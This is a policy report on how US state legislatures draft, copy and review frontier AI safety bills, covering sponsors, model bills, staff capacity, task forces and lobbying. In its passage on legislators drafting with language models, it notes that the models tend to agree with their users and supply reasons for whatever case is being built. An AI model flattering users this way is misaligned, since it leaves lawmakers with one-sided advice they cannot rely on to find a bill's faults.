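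But the same findings also show that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. A company that never published a framework now has to, and one that drops a commitment has to explain why in public. The least careful developers will have to make real changes, while the rest will have to change little. Whether these requirements make a bill serious depends on which developers a legislator expects to cause trouble, which can't be learned from the bill's text.

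The Illinois law goes further for people who think transparency is too mild, but its audit requirement raises Frazier's fourth objection again. That requirement is the most demanding duty in any of the three laws, and it may also be the hardest to carry out if there are too few competent auditors in 2028.

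## Who writes the text

Legislators rarely write every word of the frontier AI bills they sponsor. Outside groups, companies and other states supply much of the wording, and some legislators now draft with language models, the technology behind chatbots. Knowing where a clause came from helps show who had a chance to check it and why several laws have the same faults.

### Sponsors and their drafting partners

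New York's Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, comes closest to being his own technical expert. He has a master's degree in computer science with a focus on machine learning and worked in the industry for almost a decade, he told Tech Brew in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025). He worked at a start-up that used early transformers, the model design behind today's chatbots. He also spent four years at the data company Palantir and left because of its work for the immigration authorities, according to City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations* (2025).

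Bores took some of his ideas from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, according to Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. He sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024, and they returned it with proposed changes. He sent out another draft that December, published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June. He told City & State that he knew from working in the industry that people sometimes write rules nobody can comply with.

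Developers are the best people to ask whether a duty is impossible to meet, but they have a reason to call an expensive duty impossible. A sponsor who has built similar systems can sometimes tell whether a duty is impossible or just expensive.

Scott Wiener is a lawyer rather than an engineer. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* cites a New York Times report that he got the idea for SB 1047 at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. He relied on outside groups for the details. California calls the legislator a bill's "author" and calls an outside organisation that formally backs the bill, often after helping to write it, a "sponsor". The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed three sponsors for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

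Friendly and hostile accounts agree that these groups shaped the text. Astral Codex Ten, which was sympathetic to the bill, credits them with much of its detail. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which was hostile to it, claims that the Center for AI Safety and its head, Dan Hendrycks, drafted the bill "in all but name". But it also quotes the centre's lawyer as saying that the centre set up its lobbying arm after policymakers, including Wiener, made inquiries. Wiener seems to have sought out experts rather than introducing whatever a lobbyist brought him.

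The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee again lists Encode and Economic Security California Action as sponsors of SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, a San Francisco advocacy group. Wiener also drew on a panel of experts that Newsom convened after his veto. Encode AI (2025) credits the panel's recommendations for the provisions Wiener added in July 2025.

Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, was a sales manager at Google and at the business software company Workday, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In his first year in office he passed a law that lets people move their data between social networks. His frontier bill, HB 286, used the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same 15-day period for reporting incidents. The bill as introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency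 Amendments* (2026), also required child protection plans, which SB 53 does not.

The Secure AI Project helped shape Fiefia's bill too, according to TechBuzz News (2026). With Encode, it commissioned a poll in which more than 90% of Utah voters supported every part of the bill, Deseret News (2026) reports. It also hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House to lobby, according to a critical account in the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. A group this committed to a bill can supply technical knowledge that a legislature lacks, but the legislature needs someone else to look for the bill's faults.

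### One informed legislator or many informed staffers

Bores makes a version of the argument that one informed legislator matters more than a well-informed staff. He told Tech Brew that members from similar districts vote much the same way, but that a member with unusual expertise may introduce bills that nobody else would. He was running for Congress at the time, so he had an obvious interest in saying this. Still, staff can't introduce bills, and without Bores, Wiener and Fiefia, their legislatures might have had no frontier bill to consider.

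It is less clear whether an informed sponsor also produces a better text. Wiener had no technical training but produced a law that even Dean Ball thought technically sophisticated. Bores had plenty of it, yet the amended RAISE Act contains an undefined term and a wrong cross-reference. A machine learning degree doesn't help anyone spot a wrong section number, which a patient staff lawyer might have found in an afternoon.

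Despite his expertise, Bores also introduced a consumer protection bill modelled on Colorado's 2024 AI law, which Colorado could not make work and has since replaced. He told City & State that he did not consider the bill the last word on the subject and wanted to align New York with other states.

The sponsor matters most in getting a serious bill introduced and choosing its basic design, but staff matter more for whether the wording does what the sponsor intended. We can't tell from these three cases how far either could replace the other, because all three sponsors had help from outside specialists. A frontier bill from an uninformed sponsor with expert staff would be a better test, but there is no well-known example.

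### Model bills

Companies and advocacy groups also write complete model bills and offer them to any legislator willing to introduce one. Pham and colleagues searched 1,804 state and federal bills for text from three such model bills. Workday reportedly wrote and promoted the first. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released the second, the Online Civil Rights Act, in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative legislators and businesses, completed the third in August 2024.

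The researchers' software split the bills into sentences, ignored any shorter than ten words, and compared the rest with each template. It scored each pair by how many characters one would have to insert or delete to turn one sentence into the other. A standard form of this score is:

similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) ÷ (combined length of the two sentences)

If a legislator copies a 100-character sentence but replaces a 15-character phrase with an entirely different one of the same length, the change takes 15 deletions and 15 insertions, so the similarity is 1 − 30/200, or 85%. Replacing 25 characters lowers it to 75%. The researchers used a "partial" version, which looks for the best-matching stretch of the longer text, so words added before or after a copied sentence have little effect on the score. They called a bill highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's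 sentences scored 80% or more.

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the sample, resembled any of these templates. Members of Congress introduced five of the 12 that resembled the Lawyers' Committee's text. All the bills resembling Workday's came from the states, and those resembling ALEC's came from Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah. Fewer bills resembled Workday's text in 2025, partly because the data cover less than four months of that year. Pham and colleagues suggest that critical press coverage in 2024 may also have discouraged legislators from using it.

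The method probably misses a good deal of copying. It can't detect a borrowed idea in new words, and its cut-off excludes some bills that a human reader would include. Reporters at The Record had found Workday's language in six state bills, including Connecticut's SB 2, but SB 2 fell below the researchers' cut-off. The software also found an Oklahoma bill that the reporters had missed.

The researchers also compared only the latest version of each bill, so they would miss a template that a sponsor had copied and a committee had then rewritten. They cut bills of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around AI-related keywords, because long bills often mention AI in only a few sections. This left an average of 23% of the text of those bills, and the comparison missed any copied sentences in the rest.

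A match between a bill and a template doesn't show who copied whom. Four bills from 2023 resembled the Lawyers' Committee's template, which the group didn't release until December of that year. Three resembled Workday's, which became public in March 2024. The two organizations may have shown drafts to legislators privately, or they may have borrowed from the bills. Pham and colleagues say they cannot tell which happened with the Workday text.

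None of the three templates deals with frontier models, and the data end more than five months before SB 53 became law. The study shows only that few AI bills reproduce long passages from these templates. It can't show how often legislators copy from one another, which is how frontier bills have mostly spread.

### Whether legislatures with fewer resources copy more

Political scientists have studied how legislatures copy bills on subjects other than AI. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2019) compared the wording of laws that had spread from state to state and found that less professional legislatures, which have lower pay, shorter sessions and fewer staff, copied more of the text. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) found that legislators relied on ALEC's templates most when they lacked the time and resources to develop their own bills, especially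 if they were already sympathetic to business.

The frontier laws only partly fit this pattern. New York has one of the country's more professional legislatures, but it copied SB 53 very closely. It had already passed a stricter text of its own, and Governor Hochul then pushed to bring it closer to California's (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*). New York evidently could have written a different law, and copied for political reasons.

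Utah, which has a part-time legislature, is closer to what the research predicts. Fiefia got help from an outside group and used California's thresholds, though he adapted the bill to local concerns about children. If the research is right, there will be more copying of this kind as frontier bills reach smaller legislatures, which are also less likely to have anyone who can identify mistakes in the original bill.

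### The multistate working group

Legislators also share text by meeting one another. Connecticut Senator James Maroney first described plans for a group on AI in May 2023, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The group began with about 60 lawmakers and by October 2024 had more than 200, from at least 45 states. The Future of Privacy Forum organised the meetings.

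The Future of Privacy Forum called itself a neutral facilitator. According to its *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, Maroney chaired the bipartisan steering committee of lawmakers and one California official that chose the topics and speakers. Some sessions were open to outside experts and others only to lawmakers and their staff. Participants agreed not to disclose who had said what. EPIC, a privacy group, says the organisers asked it to discuss the Connecticut and Texas bills, and that its speaker urged the lawmakers to let individuals sue.

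The forum also said the group did not aim to advance particular policies, though members might release model bills on their own. In practice the distinction was small. Lawmakers from the group wrote in IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* that they were working together on legislation for 2025 and planned to publish draft model bills by early January.

Ball's account in Hyperdimensional was much less flattering. He noted that four members of the steering committee had introduced strikingly similar bills within about a year: Michelle Maldonado in Virginia, Robert Rodriguez in Colorado, Maroney in Connecticut and Giovanni Capriglione in Texas. He attributed the core of the Texas bill to "a well-funded, sophisticated organization" and thought the result was terrible.

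His best example is a clause in Capriglione's draft that banned any AI system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without their consent. Any language model can infer emotions from what a user writes, so the draft would have accidentally outlawed chatbots. Ball traces the draft's list of banned uses to the European Union's AI Act, which bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools. If the drafters did take the clause from there, they left out the limit that made it workable.

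The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) added a reply to its critics in February 2025. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, wrote that the forum had played no part in the Texas bill and that Capriglione had worked with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. He said private sources provided over 90% of the forum's funding and that the government grants critics had mentioned did not pay for the working group. The forum then withdrew because it feared misperceptions about the group would damage its wider work. By April, Maroney was describing the group as "on pause", according to Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025).

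Four similar bills from four members of one committee are good evidence that the lawmakers shared ideas and probably text, but they don't show that the forum wrote that text. The forum's specific denial covers only Texas, but Ball offers no direct evidence that it wrote the bills in the other states. The group's confidentiality let legislators admit what they didn't understand, but it also kept outsiders from learning who had supplied a clause.

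Other groups have since taken on parts of this work. In September 2025, Princeton University set up an invitation-only forum for state legislators. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, describes it as a place to build knowledge rather than pursue particular outcomes. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead a task force on state AI policy at Future Caucus, a network of younger lawmakers, according to Broadband Breakfast.

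### When copying helps and when it harms

A legislature that copies another state's bill benefits from the debate already held over it. By the time New York's negotiators turned to SB 53, California's committees, companies and advocacy groups had spent months disputing its definitions. A few negotiators in Albany were unlikely to write a more carefully examined text in a few weeks. Copying also helps companies, because they can prepare one safety framework for several states. Phillips-Robins and Singer conclude that developers do not yet face the large extra burden supporters of preemption predicted, and they note similar bills in Michigan and Utah.

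Later states can also improve what they copy. New York tightened California's rules on reporting incidents, and Illinois kept those changes and added an outside audit. But although the text had withstood criticism, SB 53 had been law for only about six months when Hochul signed New York's version, too short a time to learn much about how a law works in practice.

Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only after someone is hurt. This rule was probably a concession, though it looks like a drafting mistake. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists two relevant late changes to the bill: some kinds of incident were narrowed to those that cause harm, and the maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million.

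New York's bill originally required broader incident reporting, as Phillips-Robins and Singer note. When the state adopted California's definition, it also adopted a compromise that others had negotiated in Sacramento. A legislator in Illinois or Michigan cannot tell from the statute that a stronger version existed. They would have to read California's committee reports or ask someone who was there.

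Some of what states copy from each other is error or omission. The laws of New York and Illinois use the term "large frontier model" without defining it. The term does not appear in SB 53, so Illinois probably copied it from New York. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets out how officials should analyse the incident reports and internal-use reports that companies send them. Correcting the original law does not correct the copies. If California fixed its definition of an incident, for example, New York and Illinois would keep the old one until their own legislatures acted.

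Copying also makes agreement between states less informative. New York's legislative findings, which are supposed to record what its members believed, are mostly the same as California's. The second and third legislatures started from the first one's text, and some of the same advocacy groups worked in more than one state, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the duties are sound than if each legislature had settled on them separately. The sponsors also work together. *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement to pace frontier AI*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, sets out a public appeal to AI companies by Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois law. The three laws therefore amount to only slightly more than one independent judgement about what a frontier bill should contain.

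### Drafting and checking with language models

Language models give legislators without staff another source of text. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how Priestley uses them in Vermont, where legislators have no offices or paid staff. She uploads draft bills, asks a model to review particular provisions and considers the changes it suggests. She also uses models to summarize long bills in a few sentences for colleagues whose support she wants.

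Priestley found a California law while using an AI model to compare how states protect the data they hold. She asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about the law, then introduced a Vermont bill based on it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that models trained on existing laws may make new ones more conventional. He also thought AI might write better first drafts than some of the interns who now write them.

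Priestley worries more about text that no lawyer has read. A lobbyist could use a model to write an amendment and hand it to a committee chair, who might add it to a bill without sending it to the legislature's lawyers. She knows of no case where this has happened. Lobbyists wrote amendments before language models existed, but an amateur's draft used to look amateurish. A model can produce text that reads like a statute but conflicts with existing law.

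She also sees a problem in her own use of models. They tend to agree with their users, and a legislator usually consults one while building a case for a bill. Someone who asks why a duty is workable will get reasons. Asking the model to argue for a company that wants to evade the duty would probably be more useful, though McQue does not report anyone trying it.

AI bills also raise a conflict of interest, because they would regulate the companies that make the models. Priestley has wondered whether a model would play down the risks of AI, and was surprised when it gave her evidence of them. Her experience suggests the model isn't crudely biased, but it wouldn't reveal a tendency to suggest slightly weaker duties.

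Companies now sell more specialised tools, though it is hard to tell how widely governments use them. McQue reports that Virginia's governor ordered state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies to find regulations they could cut. McQue also lists the federal Department of Education as a client, but Vulcan's chief executive denied in a comment under the article that the company works with the department.

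McQue reports no error rate for any of these uses. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes asking trained people and language models to find the mistakes in the same draft bills and comparing the results. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws would suit such a test because they contain known faults, including the undefined term and the wrong cross-references. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a part-time legislator with no staff can't investigate thirty supposed errors to find the two that matter.

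## Who reads the bills, and how they learn the subject

California's legislature employs about 18 people for each member. Vermont's legislature employed one person for every two members in 2009, and its members still have no personal offices or aides. Few legislators in any state have time to study a long technical bill, so whether a chamber notices a fault depends heavily on who else reads the bill and what they know.

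### Measuring a legislature's capacity

Political scientists group a legislature's pay, session length and staff under the name legislative professionalism. Members on a full salary can give up other work, a long session leaves time for hearings, and staff can study what members can't. The standard measure, the Squire index, compares each state with Congress on all three. Squire (2023), in *A Squire Index Update*, gives scores for 2021, each the average of three ratios:

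score = (pay ratio + session-day ratio + staff-per-member ratio) ÷ 3

A legislature that matched Congress on everything would score 1. The median state scores 0.235.

Vermont ranks 15th on Squire's scores, ahead of Colorado, which is surprising because Vermont's legislators have no staff. It drops to 40th when Squire leaves out session days. Vermont's pay, staff and session-day ratios add up to 3 × 0.296 = 0.888, and its pay and staff ratios alone add up to 2 × 0.069 = 0.138, so its session-day ratio must be 0.75. The same calculation gives Illinois only 0.42. Vermont reported far more session days than usual in 2020, when the pandemic led many legislatures to adjourn late.

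Session days are hard to count even in a normal year. When a state reports only calendar days, Squire multiplies them by five-sevenths. NCSL's *Legislator Income and State Income/Cost of Living* (2024) gives Alabama's limit as 30 legislative days within 105 calendar days, but the five-sevenths rule would turn those 105 days into 75.

Pay and staff are easier to compare, though the available figures come from different years. Pay figures for California and Colorado come from NCSL's *State Legislative Compensation Per Diem and Mileage*, those for New York and Utah from Ballotpedia's *State legislature*, those for Illinois from Ballotpedia's *What are state legislators paid in your state* (2019), and those for Vermont from a 2020 NCSL table. For staff, KSL's *Utah Capitol paychecks* gives totals for California, New York and Utah, NCSL's staff census gives a range for Illinois, and a Montana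 Legislature table gives older totals for Colorado and Vermont.

| State | Squire score, 2021 (rank) | Pay and staff only (rank) | Members' base pay | Staff, permanent and session | Staff per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.732 (1) | 0.681 (1) | $122,694 a year (about 2023) | 2,111 (2021) | 17.6 |
| New York | 0.699 (3) | 0.526 (2) | $142,000 a year (2025) | 2,938 (2021) | 13.8 |
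| Illinois | 0.331 (10) | 0.288 (5) | $67,836 a year (2019) | 1,000 to 2,000 (2021) | about 6 to 11 |
| Vermont | 0.296 (15) | 0.069 (40) | $743 a week in session (2020) | 86 (2009) | 0.5 |
| Colorado | 0.269 (19) | 0.163 (22) | $43,977 a year (2023) | 345 (2009) | 3.5 |
| Utah | 0.101 (46) | 0.061 (42) | $294 a legislative day (2025) | 239 (2021) | 2.3 |

These staff totals include clerks, security officers and aides who mostly answer constituents, so far fewer people analyse policy. *The State of State Legislatures*, by the advocacy group State Innovation Exchange, gives national averages of 7.9 staff per member in full-time legislatures and 1.7 in part-time ones.

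The three states with frontier laws all rank in the top ten for legislative professionalism. They are also large and lean Democratic, so professionalism may not be why they acted. Utah ranks 46th, but Doug Fiefia introduced a frontier bill there with outside help.

Research on other subjects suggests that capacity affects how closely legislatures read. Squire's review of recent studies reports that chambers in more professional legislatures amend each other's bills more often and agree to fewer of them. These legislatures also take up more scientific subjects and adopt more complex regulation, and governors veto fewer of their bills. In less professional legislatures, state agencies do more of the drafting. But governments with more professional legislatures also rely more on budget gimmicks, so members don't always use their extra capacity to write better laws.

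Bowen and Greene argue that relying only on combined scores of legislative professionalism limits research, because pay, time and staff can have different effects. *Comparing three measures of legislative professionalism* finds that the choice of measure makes little difference when researchers compare states at a single point in time, but changes the results of almost every study covering eight or more periods. Staff probably matter more than members' salaries for catching a mistake in a compute threshold, but none of these measures covers whether anyone on the staff understands AI.

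### What each kind of staff does with an AI bill

A sponsor who wants frontier developers to undergo a yearly outside audit, as in Illinois, first sends the request to a drafting office. Ballotpedia's *State legislative research service bureaus* lists these offices as the Legislative Bill Drafting Commission in New York, the Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel in Utah and the Legislative Council in Vermont. The drafter defines "auditor", checks the clause against existing law and makes sure the penalty section covers a missed audit. GovBuddy (2026), in a blog post for lobbyists, describes an Ohio drafting attorney handling a confidential request from a first-term member. Confidentiality lets new members ask basic questions without embarrassment, but presumably makes it harder for the drafter to ask an engineer whether the audit is possible.

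A committee analyst asks who is qualified to do the audit, what they would examine, and what the state would learn. Analysts also summarise the arguments for and against the bill. Because they cover the same subjects for several years, they may remember how an earlier bill failed. They have the best chance of noticing if an auditor would only check whether a developer had followed its own weak framework.

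Fiscal analysts estimate what a bill would cost the state, such as the salaries of the lawyers who would read the audit reports. Their estimate usually leaves out the developer's costs and the value of preventing a disaster, but it can still help identify a weak bill. If the attorney general is supposed to enforce a technical law and the estimate includes no new staff, the state probably has no serious plan to enforce it.

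These analysts have little time for each bill. *Overview of Legislative Staff and Staffing Structures*, a set of NCSL slides by Williams, shows a fiscal office with a director, 15 analysts and support staff. State Innovation Exchange reports that the average legislature introduced 3,036 bills in its 2021 session. If half of those needed an estimate, each analyst in an office of 15 would have about 100 to write.

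Party aides advise members on how a bill fits the party's aims, who opposes it and how the leadership wants them to vote. Colorado Legislative Council Staff report that the state senate's majority party was funded for 13.4 full-time posts in 2025–26 and the minority for 8.2. That is about 22 full-time staff to advise 35 senators on every subject. A party aide is unlikely to specialise in AI unless the leadership makes it a priority.

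The personal aide to a bill's sponsor negotiates amendments and has to know the text well. Any other member's aide may be the only person paid to explain what the bill would mean for that member's district, and in Vermont these members have no such aide.

### What a committee analysis told members about SB 53

Committee staff in California publish an analysis of a bill before members vote on it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 shows what a well-staffed committee can offer.

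The staff compared SB 53 with the vetoed SB 1047, so members who remembered the fight over the earlier bill could see immediately that SB 53 was milder. They also named the advocacy groups sponsoring it, so members could take those groups' interests into account.

Among the late changes to the bill, the tenfold cut in the maximum penalty was easy to understand. For a company at the $500 million revenue line, the largest fine fell from 2% of yearly revenue to 0.2%. The narrower duty to report incidents was harder to evaluate, because a legislator would have had to work out how it applied to stolen model weights.

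The analysis gave members enough information to ask about this, but they passed the bill with the limit in it. Even after staff point out a weakness, members can decide that a weaker bill is better than none.

SB 53 also became law with its two conflicting definitions of a critical safety incident, possibly because negotiators narrowed one further than the other. A reader could find the mismatch by slowly comparing two sections of the bill, without knowing anything about AI. Even California's legislature, the best-staffed in the country, missed it or chose to leave it.

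### What smaller legislatures use instead

A member of a part-time legislature often has to rely on the sponsor's summary, the hearing testimony and whatever the drafting lawyer has time to explain. Agencies provide some additional help, and outside institutes provide more. When a Kansas committee considered an AI task force in February 2026, the Kansas Health Institute, a nonpartisan research group, gave neutral testimony comparing similar bodies elsewhere, according to *Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies*, by the institute's analyst Rowell (2026). A California committee's own staff would do similar work, but members of part-time legislatures get it only when an institute happens to cover the subject.

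McQue reports that some legislators and lobbyists also use AI tools to transcribe videos of hearings, which lets them follow hundreds of bills in several committees and states. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, says this lets her "be in more places at one time". She has another person check what she develops with a model, but doesn't know how many of her colleagues do the same. If no witness explained a bill's technical fault at the hearing, the tool won't find it in the transcript.

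### The obstacles to learning

Lack of time is the most obvious problem. The Durango Herald contrasts year-round legislatures such as California's and New York's with Colorado's, whose sessions are limited to 120 days. If a frontier AI bill arrives halfway through such a session, the committee has about two months to learn the subject alongside its other work. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) notes that even Vermont's AI task force, which was set up to study AI, recorded having too little time to work out which AI applications state agencies should use.

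A legislature also loses knowledge when members and staff leave. Alex Bores, for example, ran for Congress soon after sponsoring the RAISE Act. A legislature that relies on one specialist sponsor can lose most of its AI expertise in one election. Drafting attorneys and committee analysts may stay longer than members, but they are attractive hires for companies and lobbying firms that need people who understand the new laws.

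In its study of which AI bills pass, Brookings suggests that legislatures in states with fewer technical workers have fewer local experts to consult, which makes it harder for them to assess risks and design policy. This is the researchers' interpretation of a pattern in bill outcomes, and they did not interview legislative staff.

Experts also disagree, or raise points that a non-specialist can't easily weigh. In Gaikwad and colleagues' interviews with members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, one member described industry as "begging for guardrails", while another warned that the large model companies have "enormous influence" and their own interests. A third criticised a proposal to make companies disclose how many tokens their models process, as an indicator of energy use, because the number is "fairly meaningless" without the source of the energy. Most legislators could read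 such a clause carefully and still think it would reveal a data centre's environmental impact.

### AI task forces

Many states have set up a temporary body to study AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, searched every state for such bodies, using up to 64 queries per state. They found AI committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, counted 34 states studying AI, 24 through a special group and ten through a standing committee. These figures come from the opening of their article, reposted in *From Brookings* (2026).

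Legislators, agency officials and outside specialists usually sit on these bodies. Rowell compared 16 bills and resolutions from 13 states and territories in 2025. Most of the proposed bodies would last one to two years, and none could write or enforce rules. Legislators co-chair Mississippi's new task force, which includes the attorney general and the state's technology agency. The public generally pays for these bodies, often through staff time, and West Virginia's law requires agencies to provide administrative support.

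These committees hear from many people in industry. Migineishvili and colleagues found that of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's task force, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Companies can explain how their systems work, but legislators new to AI are hearing mostly from the companies they might regulate.

Most of the 18 reports would be little help to a legislator assessing a frontier bill. Migineishvili and colleagues coded every risk the reports mentioned and compared the results with a database of risks drawn from 65 research documents.

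| Risk | Research documents mentioning it | Committee reports mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

The first three rows describe the harms that frontier laws address. Three of the 18 reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. (The study's text gives 13% for the first figure, but three reports out of 18 is about 17%, which fits the table.)

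The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees because the database draws on documents chosen for classifying AI risks, while the committees also had to consider jobs, schools and government services. Most of the reports also predate the first frontier laws. California's report in the sample is a 2023 study of generative AI, and the sample leaves out the state's 2025 expert report on frontier models. New York has no report among the 18, so its legislators learned about frontier AI some other way.

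The vagueness of the recommendations is harder to excuse. Some reports never defined AI, while Oregon's committee existed largely to find definitions. Georgia's committee urged the state to keep monitoring and updating its laws without saying which laws or how. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, this vagueness often led committees to recommend more study or another committee. A legislator who relied on such a report would learn that transparency is good but not what developers should have to publish.

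Migineishvili and colleagues cite a study by Parinandi and others that found states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may not have caused the laws, because states already interested in regulating AI are also more likely to set up a committee. Passing more laws also doesn't show that legislators learned to write better ones.

### North Carolina's AI council

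North Carolina's council belongs to the executive branch and mostly advises on the state's own use of AI. Its members' accounts are still useful because published reports seldom include how members of such a body learned the subject. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members for 30 to 45 minutes each, five before the council published its roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards.

Members looked first to other states. One described the search as "Who else has done this?", and another valued staff for researching what other states had done. This saves time, but a council may take a text's adoption elsewhere as evidence that somebody has checked it.

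Capacity also shaped what the council proposed. One member said the council had timed some commitments around what agencies could manage. Another heard more feedback from a vendor than from constituents, and others noted that the council had no community activists or young people. Nobody in these accounts describes a company dictating the roadmap, but company views were the easiest to get.

The council's work has not yet helped the legislature with Senate Bill 735, its closest equivalent to a frontier bill, which would require AI developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The state senate sent the bill to the appropriations committee, which handles the budget, in March 2025, the day after it was filed, and it has not moved since. The roadmap instead sets out a package of bills on child safety, privacy and fraud for 2027. The case shows that a state can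 invest heavily in learning about AI while its frontier bill stalls, but nine interviews in one state are too few to show how typical the council is.

### Fellowships, training and networks

Science fellowships put a technical person inside the legislature. The California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit, places scientists and engineers with doctorates in legislative offices and committees for a year. The programme began in 2009 with money from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. A fellow can read a research paper for a committee and tell its staff whether experts are answering the same question. But few fellows specialise in machine learning, and the legislature loses their knowledge when the year ends unless it hires them.

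NCSL trains far more people, but much more briefly. It holds meetings and online sessions for legislators and staff, and has a task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy. States pay it dues, and companies and foundations also contribute. In a session of an hour or two, a committee analyst can learn what training compute is, but probably not how to judge whether 10^26 operations is still the right threshold.

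Networks let legislators ask one another for help. Future Caucus, where Fiefia and Priestley lead an AI task force, brings together younger members of both parties. The Future of Privacy Forum's working group did something similar on a larger scale until the forum withdrew, and Princeton's policy forum now also brings legislators together. A legislator with no staff can call another member and learn which clause caused trouble elsewhere. Networks are inexpensive, which makes them useful to part-time legislatures. However, their members may all have learned the subject from the same few people.

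No published evaluation appears to show whether any of these programmes improves AI bills. Attendance and satisfaction are easy to measure but reveal little about drafting. A better test would be to give trained and untrained staff the same flawed bill and compare how many faults they find. Existing experiments on how legislators respond to expert information measure persuasion rather than the ability to find mistakes. Fellowships would be the easiest to test, because a programme with more suitable applicants than places could fill some places by lottery.

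### Which states propose AI bills

Researchers can count bills much more easily than judge them. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank Brookings, examines 385 state AI bills. It looks for combinations of conditions that active states share, rather than estimating the effect of each condition separately.

The paper found two combinations behind high bill activity: a younger population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high income per person with a Democratic governor. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both. States with few bills tended to be Republican-leaning, or older and poorer.

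A legislature's professionalism is only loosely related to how many AI bills it has. In *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, Langehennig (2025) used keywords to count AI bills in 43 states in 2023 and 2024, and compared the totals with the Squire rankings of legislative professionalism. Professional, Democratic-controlled legislatures such as California's and New York's had many bills. But Virginia ranked 33rd for professionalism and fifth for AI bills, and Texas ranked 24th for professionalism and seventh for AI bills. A few interested members were apparently enough to put Virginia ahead of most full-time legislatures.

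Langehennig uses the number of bills to measure innovation and admits that the measure is crude. It is an even worse measure of quality. The VCU Wilder School counted 888 state AI bills between 2019 and 2024, of which 169 ordered a study or created a task force or other body. A state that proposed five study groups could rank above one that spent the session improving a single frontier bill. A bill introduced in both chambers can also count twice.

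The number of bills that pass is no better a measure of legislatures' judgment. In Brookings' later analysis, bills on responsible governance, many of which set up institutions, had the highest success rate, with 44 of 114 becoming law. Richer and better-educated states had more failures. The researchers think these states propose more ambitious and technical bills, which then receive more scrutiny and divide the groups with an interest in them. If so, a high failure rate may mean that committees are catching weak bills, or that companies are stopping serious ones. To tell which, somebody would have to read the failed bills and score them without knowing which state each came from.

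## How experts, lobbyists and colleagues sway legislators

Most legislators who vote on a frontier AI bill have not read it closely, so their votes depend on what staff, scientists, lobbyists, voters and colleagues tell them. Political scientists have tested some of these influences by giving information to randomly chosen legislators and comparing them with the rest. Only one of the main experiments dealt with AI. None of the researchers set out to test whether legislators can tell a good bill from a bad one, though one did so by accident.

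### What gets a legislator's attention

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Others received facts and a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Half of the six versions of the email presented AI as a matter of economic and international competition, and half as a matter of ethics. Every email invited the office to a webinar.

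Emails containing facts raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and emails containing stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, and the difference between them is small. If ten in every hundred control offices had responded, about 13 would have responded to either the factual email or the story. The ethical framing worked as well as the economic one.

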